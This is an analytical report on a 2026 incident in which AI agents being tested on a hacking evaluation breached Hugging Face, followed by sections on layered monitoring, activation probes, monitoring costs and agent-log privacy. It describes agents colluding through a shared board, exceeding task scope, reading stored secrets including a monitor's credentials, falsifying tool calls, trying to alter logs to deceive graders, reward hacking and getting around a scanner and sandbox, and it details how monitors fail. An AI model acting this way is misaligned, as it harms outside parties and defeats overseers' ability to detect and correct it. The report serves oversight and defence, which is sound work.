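In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation described earlier, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July, nine days after the break-in began. By then its staff had seen several signs of trouble, the first in May. Investigators later reconstructed most of what happened from stored records, so missing data explains little of the delay.

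The dates and times below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. All times are in UTC.

### Late May: staff see the message board

OpenAI blocked internet access in many of its training and test runs and expected most agents to work alone. Agents could still download software packages from Artifactory, a service on OpenAI's internal network. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents were also using Artifactory to reach the internet.

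Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and some cases of forbidden internet access, two of the behaviours that mattered most in July. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a later alert, on 5 July, didn't know about the board or how significant it was. OpenAI doesn't say what the team did with its observation. It seems to have lacked a way for staff who notice odd behaviour to alert the staff who respond to incidents.

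The internal research model behind most of the July activity was in training while the board and the internet access existed, so stopping those runs in May might also have changed what it learned.

### 27 June: an alert, and a run that continued

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. The next day, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a scan of many network addresses for services that respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

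The responders knew what had happened, which evaluation was responsible and that the agents were communicating. They don't appear to have found the new administrator accounts. The first mention of their discovery in OpenAI's report is in the events of 5 July.

OpenAI doesn't give reasons for the advice. One possible reason is that the agent had been assigned to hack, so a port sweep looked like part of the task. The responders had to judge whether the action was within the task's scope, as in AISI's hacking tests. A list of permitted targets, stored with each run, would have let them do this quickly.

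### 5 July: an outage leads to a security incident

Heavy use by agents made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July, and a monitoring alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised add-ons that could run commands, and changed settings. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running early on 6 July, and the evaluations resumed the next day.

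The responders treated the problem as a flaw in Artifactory and reported it to the software's developer. They closed the routes they knew about, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they looked into why the agents had used them. The leaders in charge also didn't know that agents were using the service to communicate, which other responders had established eight days earlier. The rebuild cleared the board only as a side effect.

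On 6 July, agents tried three times to reach outside addresses through the new version and failed. At 00:06 on 8 July, another attempt succeeded, and agents set up a new board later that day. The failed attempts were an early sign that the agents' behaviour hadn't changed, but OpenAI doesn't say whether those attempts triggered an alert.

### 16–20 July: two companies compare evidence

At 04:38 on 11 July, a Hugging Face server returned confidential data to an agent. Over the next two days, agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems, until the company cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI's list of key events includes no OpenAI alert between 5 and 19 July.

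Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. It had evidence of the attacker's actions but not of the runs, prompts or models behind them. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

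At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual identity-related requests from accounts associated with Artifactory. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping its runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used those credentials, but a monitoring tool is less trustworthy once the agents it monitors can obtain its credentials.

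Responders connected the two companies' findings on 20 July. They found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. Neither company could have made this match from its own records alone. If Hugging Face had found and recognised the server's address before its disclosure, it could have called OpenAI several days earlier, but it is unclear when the address was found.

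| From | To | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| First note on the board, 12 May | First confirmed leak from Hugging Face, 11 July | 59 days |
| Network alert, 27 June | First confirmed leak | About 2 weeks |
| Security incident opened, 5 July | First confirmed leak | 5 days 9 hours |
| First confirmed leak | Identity alert, 19 July | 8 days 7 hours |
| Identity alert | OpenAI starts stopping runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |

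Before OpenAI published its report, The Decoder wrote that OpenAI had taken at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its models were responsible. The gap was almost ten weeks if counted from the first note on the board.

### OpenAI's review of past runs

After the incident, OpenAI improved its monitors' recall for the kinds of behaviour involved, then searched the reasoning, actions and final outputs of millions of past training and evaluation runs.

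In one training run that contributed to the internal model, the rate of out-of-bounds probing increased over time. OpenAI says most of this probing consisted of searching for hidden files or evaluation code, inspecting network or system settings, and testing the limits of the tools provided. In the same analysis, serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. A chart that counted every unauthorised message equally would not have shown this rise, because the overall rate stayed roughly constant.

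Reward records would not have shown it either. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular "updated" time on a locally hosted social media site. The site had no way to set that time, so the agent explored its environment, gained full control of the machine and changed the time from there. The agent received a positive reward, so training made similar behaviour more likely.

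The upward trend in probing is useful evidence, but OpenAI's explanation isn't the only possible one. The company says that agents probed most when the expected tools or internet access were missing or faulty. If more tasks broke later in training, the rate would have risen even if the model had not changed. A rate per broken task would help distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI doesn't publish one. It also doesn't give the monitor's recall or false-positive rate.

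### METR and Redwood's review

Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), counts about 1,200 agents on the main board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

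Participation spread quickly, and more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. Many recognised that they were breaking the rules, and one wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did, so operators can't count on agents to report one another.

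The reviewers' evidence improved greatly between visits.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of relevant agent activity |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Just over 90% |

OpenAI had selected the earlier transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. For the last visit, it searched for every ExploitGym run that mentioned the board's location. To check how complete the new set was, the reviewers sampled 100 messages at random from the board and looked for their authors. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for about six more. This check is worth copying because investigators who select transcripts by known signs of trouble tend to confirm what they already know.

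The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The reviewers estimated the action times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. Most of these tests covered stretches with many known times. Recording a timestamp with each tool call, as an OpenTelemetry span does, would have made the estimates unnecessary.

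Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. One of the reviewers' AI assistants overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described a malicious code submission without making clear that it was deceptive. The reviewers checked samples by hand, but they could not rule out further errors or deliberate deception.

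The review covered only 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its planned fixes. The account of who saw each alert, and what they decided, therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements.

METR accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that it made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators.

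### What Hugging Face recovered

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The blogger Dubach added up the daily totals in the company's report and got 17,613 actions, the first at 02:28 on 9 July. The Decoder reports about 17,600 actions over two and a half days. Since the agents kept their access until 13 July, those two and a half days probably cover only their time inside Hugging Face's production systems.

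These totals can't be compared with METR's, because one agent could take many actions without posting a message. Hugging Face first described an attack by "an autonomous AI agent", while METR later counted about 700 participants. The number of separate runs can't always be determined from the actions recorded at the target.

An action record is also weak evidence of motive. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI says they wanted to find solutions online. METR, which had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded that most wanted to learn how the grader worked. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time labeled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Most agents apparently had both motives, but the reviewers didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

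### Did agents alter the logs?

OpenAI found that agents sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs so that an automated grader wouldn't detect their cheating. The agents discussed these attempts openly in their chain of thought. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read, and that it saw little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

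That reassurance is harder to interpret because METR found that agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 of its transcripts, or about 7%. In some cases, the transcript showed one command and its supposed result when a different command had run. All the cases the reviewers found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts. They found no agent that successfully changed an earlier entry in its actual transcript.

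The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI means that nobody rewrote its logs after the fact, or that its graders and monitors used different logs from the ones METR received. OpenAI doesn't specify which in its report. In either case, a log that accurately copies a false tool result still contains false information. A separate record of running programs, like the one Dai and colleagues kept, could have shown which commands OpenAI's agents actually ran.

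Deceiving the grader was also pointless, because OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the answer. Many agents already had the correct answer to their task but believed that the grader would read their transcripts and reject it.

OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored them. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed the messages but cannot rule it out. Copying the messages continuously to a system the agents couldn't reach would have removed most of this doubt.

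### Recording, detection and response

The recording had gaps. Many research runs shared the same Artifactory credentials, so a login name couldn't identify the run behind a request. A run ID attached by software outside the agents' control would have solved this. Resets of an agent's working environment could also erase recent entries from its transcript, and METR estimates that they erased the record of about 3–4% of the agents' activity after the agents had found the board. But these gaps mainly made the later investigation harder, as the transcripts already contained plenty of evidence in early July.

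The main detection failure was that nobody read that evidence in time. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it used them mostly for internal coding work, including long-running sessions, and less for research runs. The alerts that reached staff came from a port sweep, an outage and unusual account activity, all side effects of what the agents were doing. There was no alert during the attack on Hugging Face.

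The earlier failures were mostly failures to act on what staff had seen. Staff saw the board in May and again in June, and the evaluations continued. In July, they restarted testing two days after discovering an administrator-level compromise. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. Missing a sign and failing to act on one are different problems with different remedies. More monitoring can help with signs that nobody sees, but someone also needs the authority, and a clear rule, to act on the signs that staff do see.

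### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors check reasoning, tool actions and sequences of activity for signs of misbehavior such as cheating, deception and attempts to get around safeguards.

The new response process sets deadlines:

1. When a monitor surfaces concerning activity, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
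2. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment.
3. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The first deadline starts when a monitor flags the activity, which may be long after it begins. The third step matters most because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. On 27 June, responders confirmed that the alert was real but let the run continue. However, OpenAI describes this rule for its chain-of-thought monitors, and the June alert came from a network tool. When OpenAI published its report, it was still developing a broader plan for escalating both kinds of signal, along with tools to stop evaluations across the company and to stop them automatically if nobody answers a page.

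OpenAI is also adding sensors to its research machines, along with decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them. Automated tests will check whether the controls still work. A new protocol will specify which teams respond to misaligned behaviour and who can pause a run.

In preliminary experiments, the company also found that a model's tendency to attack systems outside a task's scope could fall to less than 1% of its previous level when the model used the system prompt and harness of OpenAI's Codex product. The word "could" suggests that this figure is a best case rather than an average.

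### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have detected the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Its report describes no test of this claim.

The timing in OpenAI's estimate is plausible. Agents regained internet access about 76 hours before the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face, and they discussed their plans openly. The monitor could have taken two days to flag them and still met the estimate. But OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident. If the deployed system benefited from that work, its success on the same transcripts would be weak evidence of how well it would detect a different problem. The estimate also covers only when staff would have received a page, not whether they would have stopped the runs.

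OpenAI could test the monitoring by replaying the July transcripts in order and recording when the first alert would have fired. The test should include ordinary ExploitGym runs, because a monitor that pages staff whenever an agent does its assigned hacking would soon be useless. A second test on an incident that the monitor's developers hadn't studied would provide stronger evidence. Both tests need an accurate timestamp for each action, which the transcripts METR received lacked.

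## Layered monitors and their cost

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by having a model read far more of its agents' work. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company extends this monitoring to all outside use of the model with tools, at a "significant compute cost" that it doesn't quantify. An operator who can't afford to read everything can arrange monitors in layers. Cheap monitors check every run and pass the suspicious ones to more expensive monitors, and people see only the runs that still look suspicious.

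### From counters to people

The table lists the layers from cheapest to most expensive, with the evidence each can find for the four signals.

| Layer | Reward calls | Prompt changes | Self-modification attempts | Task abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters and rules | Changed grader files, unusual scores | Any change in the prompt's hash | Writes to protected files | Limits reached, tests not run |
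| Small classifiers, including those that read activations | Signs of reward hacking | No direct evidence | Kinds that resemble the training examples | Typical wording or sequences of calls |
| Language model reading one step | An odd request to the grader | Whether an edit weakens a rule | An open edit to a test or log | Very little |
| Language model reading the whole run | Whether the work earned the score | Whether the agent followed its instructions | Attempts spread over several steps | Claims that the work doesn't support |
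| Person | Whether the grader was fair | Whether the change was sensible | Whether someone gave permission | Whether the agent had a good reason to stop |

**Counters and rules** cost almost nothing to run, because a program only compares numbers or hashes. They are the best layer for detecting prompt changes, since comparing two hashes is more reliable than reading the prompts. Rules based on an agent's normal behaviour need more upkeep. AWS warns that a baseline set once at launch produces false alarms when the agent's work legitimately changes, and can miss gradual drift.

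**Small classifiers** learn from labelled examples. Some read text or sequences of tool calls. Others, called probes, read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing each token. A probe adds little computation because the agent's model has already done most of it. But the operator needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a closed model normally lacks.

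**A language model that reads a single step** can judge an action before it happens. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most requests for a user's permission, uses such a model as a classifier. It wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, according to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarises Anthropic's figures. If errors were independent, a run of 100 harmless actions would have a 33% chance of at least one false block.

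**A language model that reads the whole run** can compare the agent's final claim with its work. Confident closing messages can mislead a model used as a judge, so its instructions matter. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) includes the text of one such judge's prompt, with instructions to give a score from 0 to 10 and not to treat the agent's explanations as a faithful account of what it did.

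**People** can find out things that no transcript contains, such as whether a manager approved an edit in a meeting. But they are slow, and their attention fades. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop reading the requests they approve. Hyrax reports a comparison in which people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). People's rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approving commands one by one is a different job from investigating an alert, but the result is still a good reason to put people last, where they see few cases and a larger share are real.

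### Why single steps are not enough

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. In one evaluation, its instructions said to post results only to Slack, but the benchmark's guide asked for them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and posted the results publicly, whereas earlier models had given up.

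In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately and tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login token, and the model then took a series of steps to get around the scanner. OpenAI argues that steps like these can each look acceptable on their own, so a monitor also has to assess the outcome they are working towards.

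The example is less clear-cut than OpenAI suggests, because the model openly stated its purpose in its reasoning and in comments to the user. A one-step monitor that read those comments might have caught it too. The shop's discount run better supports reading the whole run, because the agent's edit to the test could look like a legitimate correction to a monitor that hasn't read the rule against it.

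OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. To test it, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of internal environments in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

OpenAI did not publish the number of environments, the recall or the false-positive rate. It also notes that a replayed model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so some runs may have contained nothing to catch. The severity ratings are also debatable, because rating misses by their outcome makes the monitor look better than rating them by what the model attempted. One "low-severity" miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill, but it timed out before it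 ran. In another, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter machines that belonged to other employees.

OpenAI says the first version erred on the side of interrupting work and that it has since reduced unnecessary pauses. Without a false-positive rate, outsiders can't judge how often users had to dismiss a false alarm, or whether they were still reading the alerts carefully.

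### Reading a model's activations

Probes could in principle warn of trouble before an agent acts. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, found that signs of reward hacking often appear in a model's activations before they appear in its output. They used only one reward-hacking benchmark and did not test agents.

In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) then tried the method on agents. They fine-tuned versions of three open models (Qwen, Llama and Falcon) on harmless examples, reward-hacking examples or a mixture. The agents played a text game about household tasks, and the researchers added shortcuts to it, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming the task was complete.

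At each step, the monitor calculated a reward-hacking score from the activations and measured entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token. A simple statistical model then used these numbers, sometimes with context such as the previous action, to predict whether the next action would be bad.

The activation score alone did little to predict bad actions in general. For Qwen, flagging the riskiest 20% of steps caught 19.7% of the bad actions, no better than choosing steps at random. Adding entropy and context raised this to 30.6%. Because 53% of all actions were bad, even a perfect monitor could have caught only about 38% of them by flagging 20% of steps.

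The score was much better at predicting explicit exploits, such as choosing the easy grader. These exploits made up 2.5% of actions, and flagging 20% of steps caught 67.9% of them. Adding entropy improved the researchers' preferred measure, which averages precision over many thresholds, but lowered the share of exploits caught at the 20% threshold to 61.4%. The share caught matters more to an operator choosing a first layer, so the case for adding entropy is weaker than the paper suggests.

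A high score was also a poor guide to how often a model cheated.

| Qwen's fine-tuning examples | Mean activation score | Actions that were exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| 10% reward hacking | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| 50% reward hacking | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| Reward hacking only | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The highest-scoring version rarely took the shortcuts, while another version scored lower than the harmless one but took them 16 times as often. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that the score reflects an underlying tendency that leads to action only in some situations. A simpler explanation may be that the score partly measures which examples a model was given rather than what it is about to do, since they trained the score to tell the first version from the last.

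The results were weaker elsewhere. The Llama versions in the paper's summary used no explicit exploits, so their results couldn't test that prediction. In a shopping simulation, flagging 20% of steps caught 16.7% of Qwen's 30 bad purchases and 8.3% of Llama's 12. Both rates are below the 20% expected by chance, though the samples are small. Subtracting the reward-hacking pattern from Qwen's activations as it worked reduced cheating in some of the mixed versions, but not consistently enough for the researchers to recommend it as a safeguard.

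Probes have done better on simpler tasks. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that they outperformed much larger language models, including GPT-4o mini, at recognising harmful prompts. The paper calls these experiments preliminary, and newer language models would probably be harder to beat. Recognising a harmful prompt is also simpler than predicting an agent's next action, which depends on what its environment allows.

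### An illustration with a million runs a day

Suppose an operator handles a million runs a day, each 50,000 tokens long, and 100 of the runs are bad. A language model that reads whole runs costs $1 per million tokens, catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 0.5% of good ones. These numbers are invented.

Reading all 50 billion tokens costs $50,000 a day. The operator could instead add a first layer that passes on 2% of runs and also has a recall of 90%. The results below assume that the two layers make independent errors.

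| | Model reads every run | Model reads the 2% passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Runs read per day | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost of reading | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Bad runs caught | 90 | 81 |
| False alerts | About 5,000 | About 100 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 45% |

The first layer sends 90 of the 100 bad runs to the second, which catches 90% of them, or 81. Having the second layer read every run would catch nine more, at a cost of about $5,400 each. That is well worth the money if a bad run could be an attack on another company, but not if the typical one is a botched bug fix.

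Saving people's time may matter more than saving computing. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, it would take about 106 people working eight-hour days to check the 5,090 alerts from full reading, compared with about four people for the 181 alerts from the layered system.

The first layer also costs money, however. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) says that prices per token differ about tenfold between tiers of language models. If the first layer were a model at a tenth of the price, reading everything would cost $5,000 a day, five times as much as the second layer. Rules and probes are attractive as a first layer because they don't have to read the text again.

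### When both layers make the same mistakes

The estimate of 100 false alerts assumes that the second layer wrongly flags 0.5% of the good runs it receives, the same rate as for good runs in general. The rate could be higher because the first layer passes on runs that look suspicious, and both layers might flag legitimate security work, for instance. In the worst case, the 20,000 runs passed on include all 5,000 good runs that the second layer would wrongly flag if it read every run. The cost of reading would still fall to $1,000, but people would get as many false alerts as before.

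If both layers miss the same ten bad runs, the system catches 90 rather than 81, because the second layer detects every bad run that reaches it. The second layer alone would catch just as many, and the ten missed runs may be the most dangerous.

Shared misses matter more when any layer can raise an alert on its own. Two monitors that each miss 10% of bad runs would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but if they miss the same runs, the second adds no protection and they still miss 10%.

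Errors can also be correlated between runs. In the Hugging Face incident, about 700 agents took part in one attack. If the 100 bad runs in the illustration all used the same method, each layer might catch all of them or none. The system would still catch 81 on average, but on 19% of such days it would catch none.

Different layers should therefore rely on different evidence. Two language models reading the same transcript are likely to miss the same problems. This is less likely if one of the layers is instead a rule that checks file hashes. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it trains Astra's refusals of dangerous biology requests separately from the classifiers that check for them, to "decorrelate" the two safeguards, but it gives no measurement of how well this works. An operator can measure the overlap by testing both layers on the same labelled runs and counting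 the errors they share.

### Measured costs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier work in which a probe followed by a language model achieved most of the language model's performance at little more than the probe's cost. Auto mode also uses two stages, according to samsen-knowledge. In the first, a model gives a one-token answer, and the second reasons about the action only if the first flags it.

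| Test | After stage 1 | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly flagged (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

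Probes can run with very little slowdown to the model. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) reports running 1,000 small activation classifiers at once while keeping 97–98% of the model's normal speed. Each classifier used fewer than four activation features on average. Their mean accuracy over 24 tasks was 80.49%, about one percentage point below classifiers that used 16,000 features. That is good for their size but may be inadequate for a first layer. If the error rate were the same on good and bad runs, such a classifier would send nearly 20% of good runs to the language model, raising its bill in the illustration from $1,000 to about $10,000.

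Shortening the text also reduces cost. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, compress each run to a fixed length, mark likely failures with simple rules, and give the result to a single language-model judge. This method cost about a sixth as much as an existing tool, took less than an eighth of the time, and agreed more often with people about where a run had failed. The tests covered diagnosing failures, not catching misconduct, and a rule that discards text as routine could remove the only evidence of misconduct.

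Repeated reading can wipe out such savings. The cost formula in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* comes to this:

```
cost = input price × tokens read
     + output price × samples per score × tokens written
```

If a monitor rereads the whole run after every step, the number of tokens it reads grows with the square of the run's length. In a run of 50 steps of 1,000 tokens each, it reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 50,000. The total is 1,275,000 tokens, or 25.5 times the length of the run. Reading only after every tenth step reduces the total to 150,000. If the provider discounts repeated text, the bill would fall further.

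Storing the logs costs much less than reading them. At about four bytes per token, the million daily runs would fill 200 gigabytes a day. If storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month, keeping 30 days of logs would cost about $120 a month. A harness that saves the full prompt with every model call would raise this to about $3,000, because the logs would show the same quadratic growth. Saving each message once and referring back to it avoids this growth.

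Finding the relevant part of a stored run is hard. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that long runs can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. It describes storing runs in enough detail and searching them as a research problem. According to *TrajectoryDB* (2026), solving this would let operators spot a problem across many runs and then trace it to the model call or tool call that caused it.

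### Sampling without losing rare failures

An operator who keeps a random 1% of runs will, on average, keep one of the 100 bad runs in the illustration, and has a 37% chance of keeping none. This is the usual result of head sampling, which selects runs for recording when they start.

With tail sampling, the operator decides which runs to keep after they end. The operator could keep every run that a layer flagged, every run with a changed grader or a blocked edit, and a random 1% of the rest. In the illustration, the flagged runs and the random sample total about 29,800 runs, or 3% of all runs, and include about 90 of the 100 bad ones. The log should record each run's chance of selection, so an analyst can count a randomly kept run as 100 runs when estimating overall rates.

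Reviewers need the random part to find out what the first layer misses, but it has to be large. Suppose the first layer cleared 980,000 runs, ten of which are bad, and reviewers read 9,800 of them and find no bad runs. The upper bound on the rate of missed runs is then about 3 in 9,800, which allows for about 300 missed runs among the 980,000. The first layer's recall could therefore be as low as 23%.

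Recall is easier to estimate when bad runs are common. In the earlier example with 10,000 runs, if reviewers read 2,000 unflagged transcripts instead of 200 and found bad runs at the same rate, the range for recall would narrow from 47–96% to about 67–84%. Reviewers can also sample more heavily from runs that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, as long as they correct for the uneven sampling.

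Tail sampling requires the operator to hold the complete record until the run ends, which may be days later. It also discards runs that investigators may want to search when they learn of a new kind of misbehaviour, as OpenAI did with millions of past runs after the Hugging Face incident. Since reading records costs far more than storing them, it usually makes more sense to keep every run and read only a sample, where privacy rules allow it.

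### Delay before an alert

Some monitors check an action before it happens, as auto mode does, which can prevent harm but makes the agent wait. Others read along while the agent works, as OpenAI's misalignment monitor for Astra does. According to the system card, harmful actions can occur before that monitor intervenes.

The delay depends on how often the monitor reads. Suppose an agent takes a step every ten seconds, and a monitor takes 30 seconds to read the run after every tenth step. If the agent does something forbidden at step 11, the monitor starts reading after step 20 and raises an alert two minutes after the action, when the agent has taken 12 more steps. The agent could take another 180 in the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for notifying staff, so a monitor that can pause the run itself is much safer than one that only sends a message.

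When customers send Astra requests without a lasting conversation identifier, OpenAI can check each request but can't link them to review the whole run or pause the work automatically. The most dangerous and easily recognised actions, such as writing to the grader, therefore need a rule that blocks them in advance.

### How far to rely on the chain of thought

Anthropic and OpenAI differ on whether a monitor should read the agent's reasoning. According to samsen-knowledge, the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode receives only the user's messages and the tool calls, so that the agent's justifications can't influence it. OpenAI's monitor for Astra reads the reasoning and the actions together.

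Evidence from 2025 favours monitors that read a model's chain of thought. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper on reward hacking in coding tasks, found that GPT-4o could effectively monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, this way, and that doing so could work far better than reading only its actions and outputs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a wider set of tests.

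In September 2026, however, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability for Astra compared with earlier models. Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths, as did monitors that read both the reasoning and the actions. Monitors that read only the actions did better on Astra. Across the tests, monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than those limited to actions.

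Most of the decline occurs because Astra writes less reasoning, and sometimes none. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, much of the gap closed, although not in tests of destructive actions. Astra also needs less written reasoning to solve problems. AISI estimated that without writing any, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

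OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol comes from a monitor that judged behaviour by reading the chain of thought. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, it raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Some of the drop could be due to Astra writing down less evidence of misbehaviour. If the two models misbehaved equally often, these figures would mean that the monitor's recall on Astra was slightly less than half its recall on Sol. OpenAI doesn't publish either recall figure. Serious violations often show up in an agent's actions too, so lower recall is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

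Reasoning matters most when the actions are ambiguous. OpenAI's tests suggest that actions alone can reveal many highly destructive acts, but deliberate underperformance looks like an honest mistake. When researchers told Astra to do badly on coding tasks and didn't mention a monitor, the first layer of OpenAI's system caught fewer than half the cases. On multiple-choice questions, it caught almost none from either model. This fits METR's earlier results on sandbagging. Of the four signals, task abandonment would therefore become the hardest to detect if reasoning were no longer readable.

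OpenAI's chief scientist is "deeply worried by the trend", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The company says it won't accept a further decline in monitorability beyond an unspecified limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned. Fortune (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. Such a standard would help operators compare models before they build monitors around them.

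A model's admission of a violation in its reasoning is strong evidence, but operators should never clear a run because the reasoning is clean or missing. They can count how often a model writes no reasoning, and retest their monitors when a new version writes less. Many operators will have less to read than OpenAI does, because outside customers receive summaries instead of the full chain of thought. In AISI's tests, up to 80% of those summaries were missing on long simulated hacking runs.

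## Privacy, retention and the law on agent logs

Storing every run costs little compared with reading it, so the main reasons to keep less are legal and ethical. An agent's transcript contains a lot of text that no user typed, much of it about people who have never used the agent. A court may also order a company to keep transcripts it has promised to delete.

### What agent logs expose

A chat log contains what a user typed and what the model replied. An agent's log also contains whatever its tools returned. Suppose someone at the shop asks the coding agent to find out why one customer paid full price. To answer, the agent:

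- opens the customer's complaint, which includes her name and address
- reads a settings file that contains the password for the order database
- searches the staff chat, where a colleague explains that he set up the discount late because he was in hospital
- runs a database query that returns 200 other customers' orders

If the operator has turned on content recording, all of this goes into the log. The colleague and the 200 customers have no reason to suspect that an AI agent has copied their data.

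Agent logs can also contain many copies of the same password. If a password reaches the agent after the third of 20 model calls, a harness that saves the full prompt with every call will store it 17 more times, because each later prompt repeats the conversation so far. Deleting the password then means finding 18 copies, plus any memory file or summary in which the agent repeated it.

A log full of passwords is itself worth stealing, because anyone who can read the log can use them.

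### An order to keep deleted conversations

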